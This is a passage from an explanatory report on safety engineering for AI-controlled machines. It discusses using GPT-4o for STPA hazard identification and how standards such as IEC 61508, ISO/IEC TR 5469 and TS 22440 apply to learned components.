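In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) applied a modified STPA to a language model, but their example is a web application that recommends hiking trails. They argue that developers of machine-learning products rarely use STPA or FMEA because both take a lot of time and expertise, so they used GPT-4o to speed up the work. From 145 losses, it produced 1,159 hazards in a few minutes for less than two dollars, and with human supervision they merged these into 50. That is still far more than the seven to ten that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some describe missing features, such as the lack of a central dashboard, rather than dangerous states.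 A language model could help an engineer think of refilled bottles and toddlers, but someone would have to sort through its suggestions.

### Standards for AI in safety functions

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control systems working correctly. Negri argues that the established standards, such as IEC 61508, assume that engineers can specify all behaviour in advance, list every fault and validate the system once. None of these assumptions holds well for a learned detector.

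ISO and IEC have begun to address this. In 2024 they published TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI systems. Technical reports don't set requirements, so a manufacturer can't certify a robot against it. ISO and IEC have also been preparing TS 22440, a technical specification, which can set requirements. In March 2026, Negri listed it as expected that year. He also compared his supervisor with both documents and found that it fitted them, but this was Amazon's own assessment, and he could only have used a draft of TS 22440.

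One approach in TR 5469 uses safety functions that contain no AI to protect people from an AI-controlled machine. The age limit for location records could work this way, since a few lines of ordinary code can compare two times and block the grasp if the record is too old. The contents check fits less well because it sometimes depends on a person's answer.
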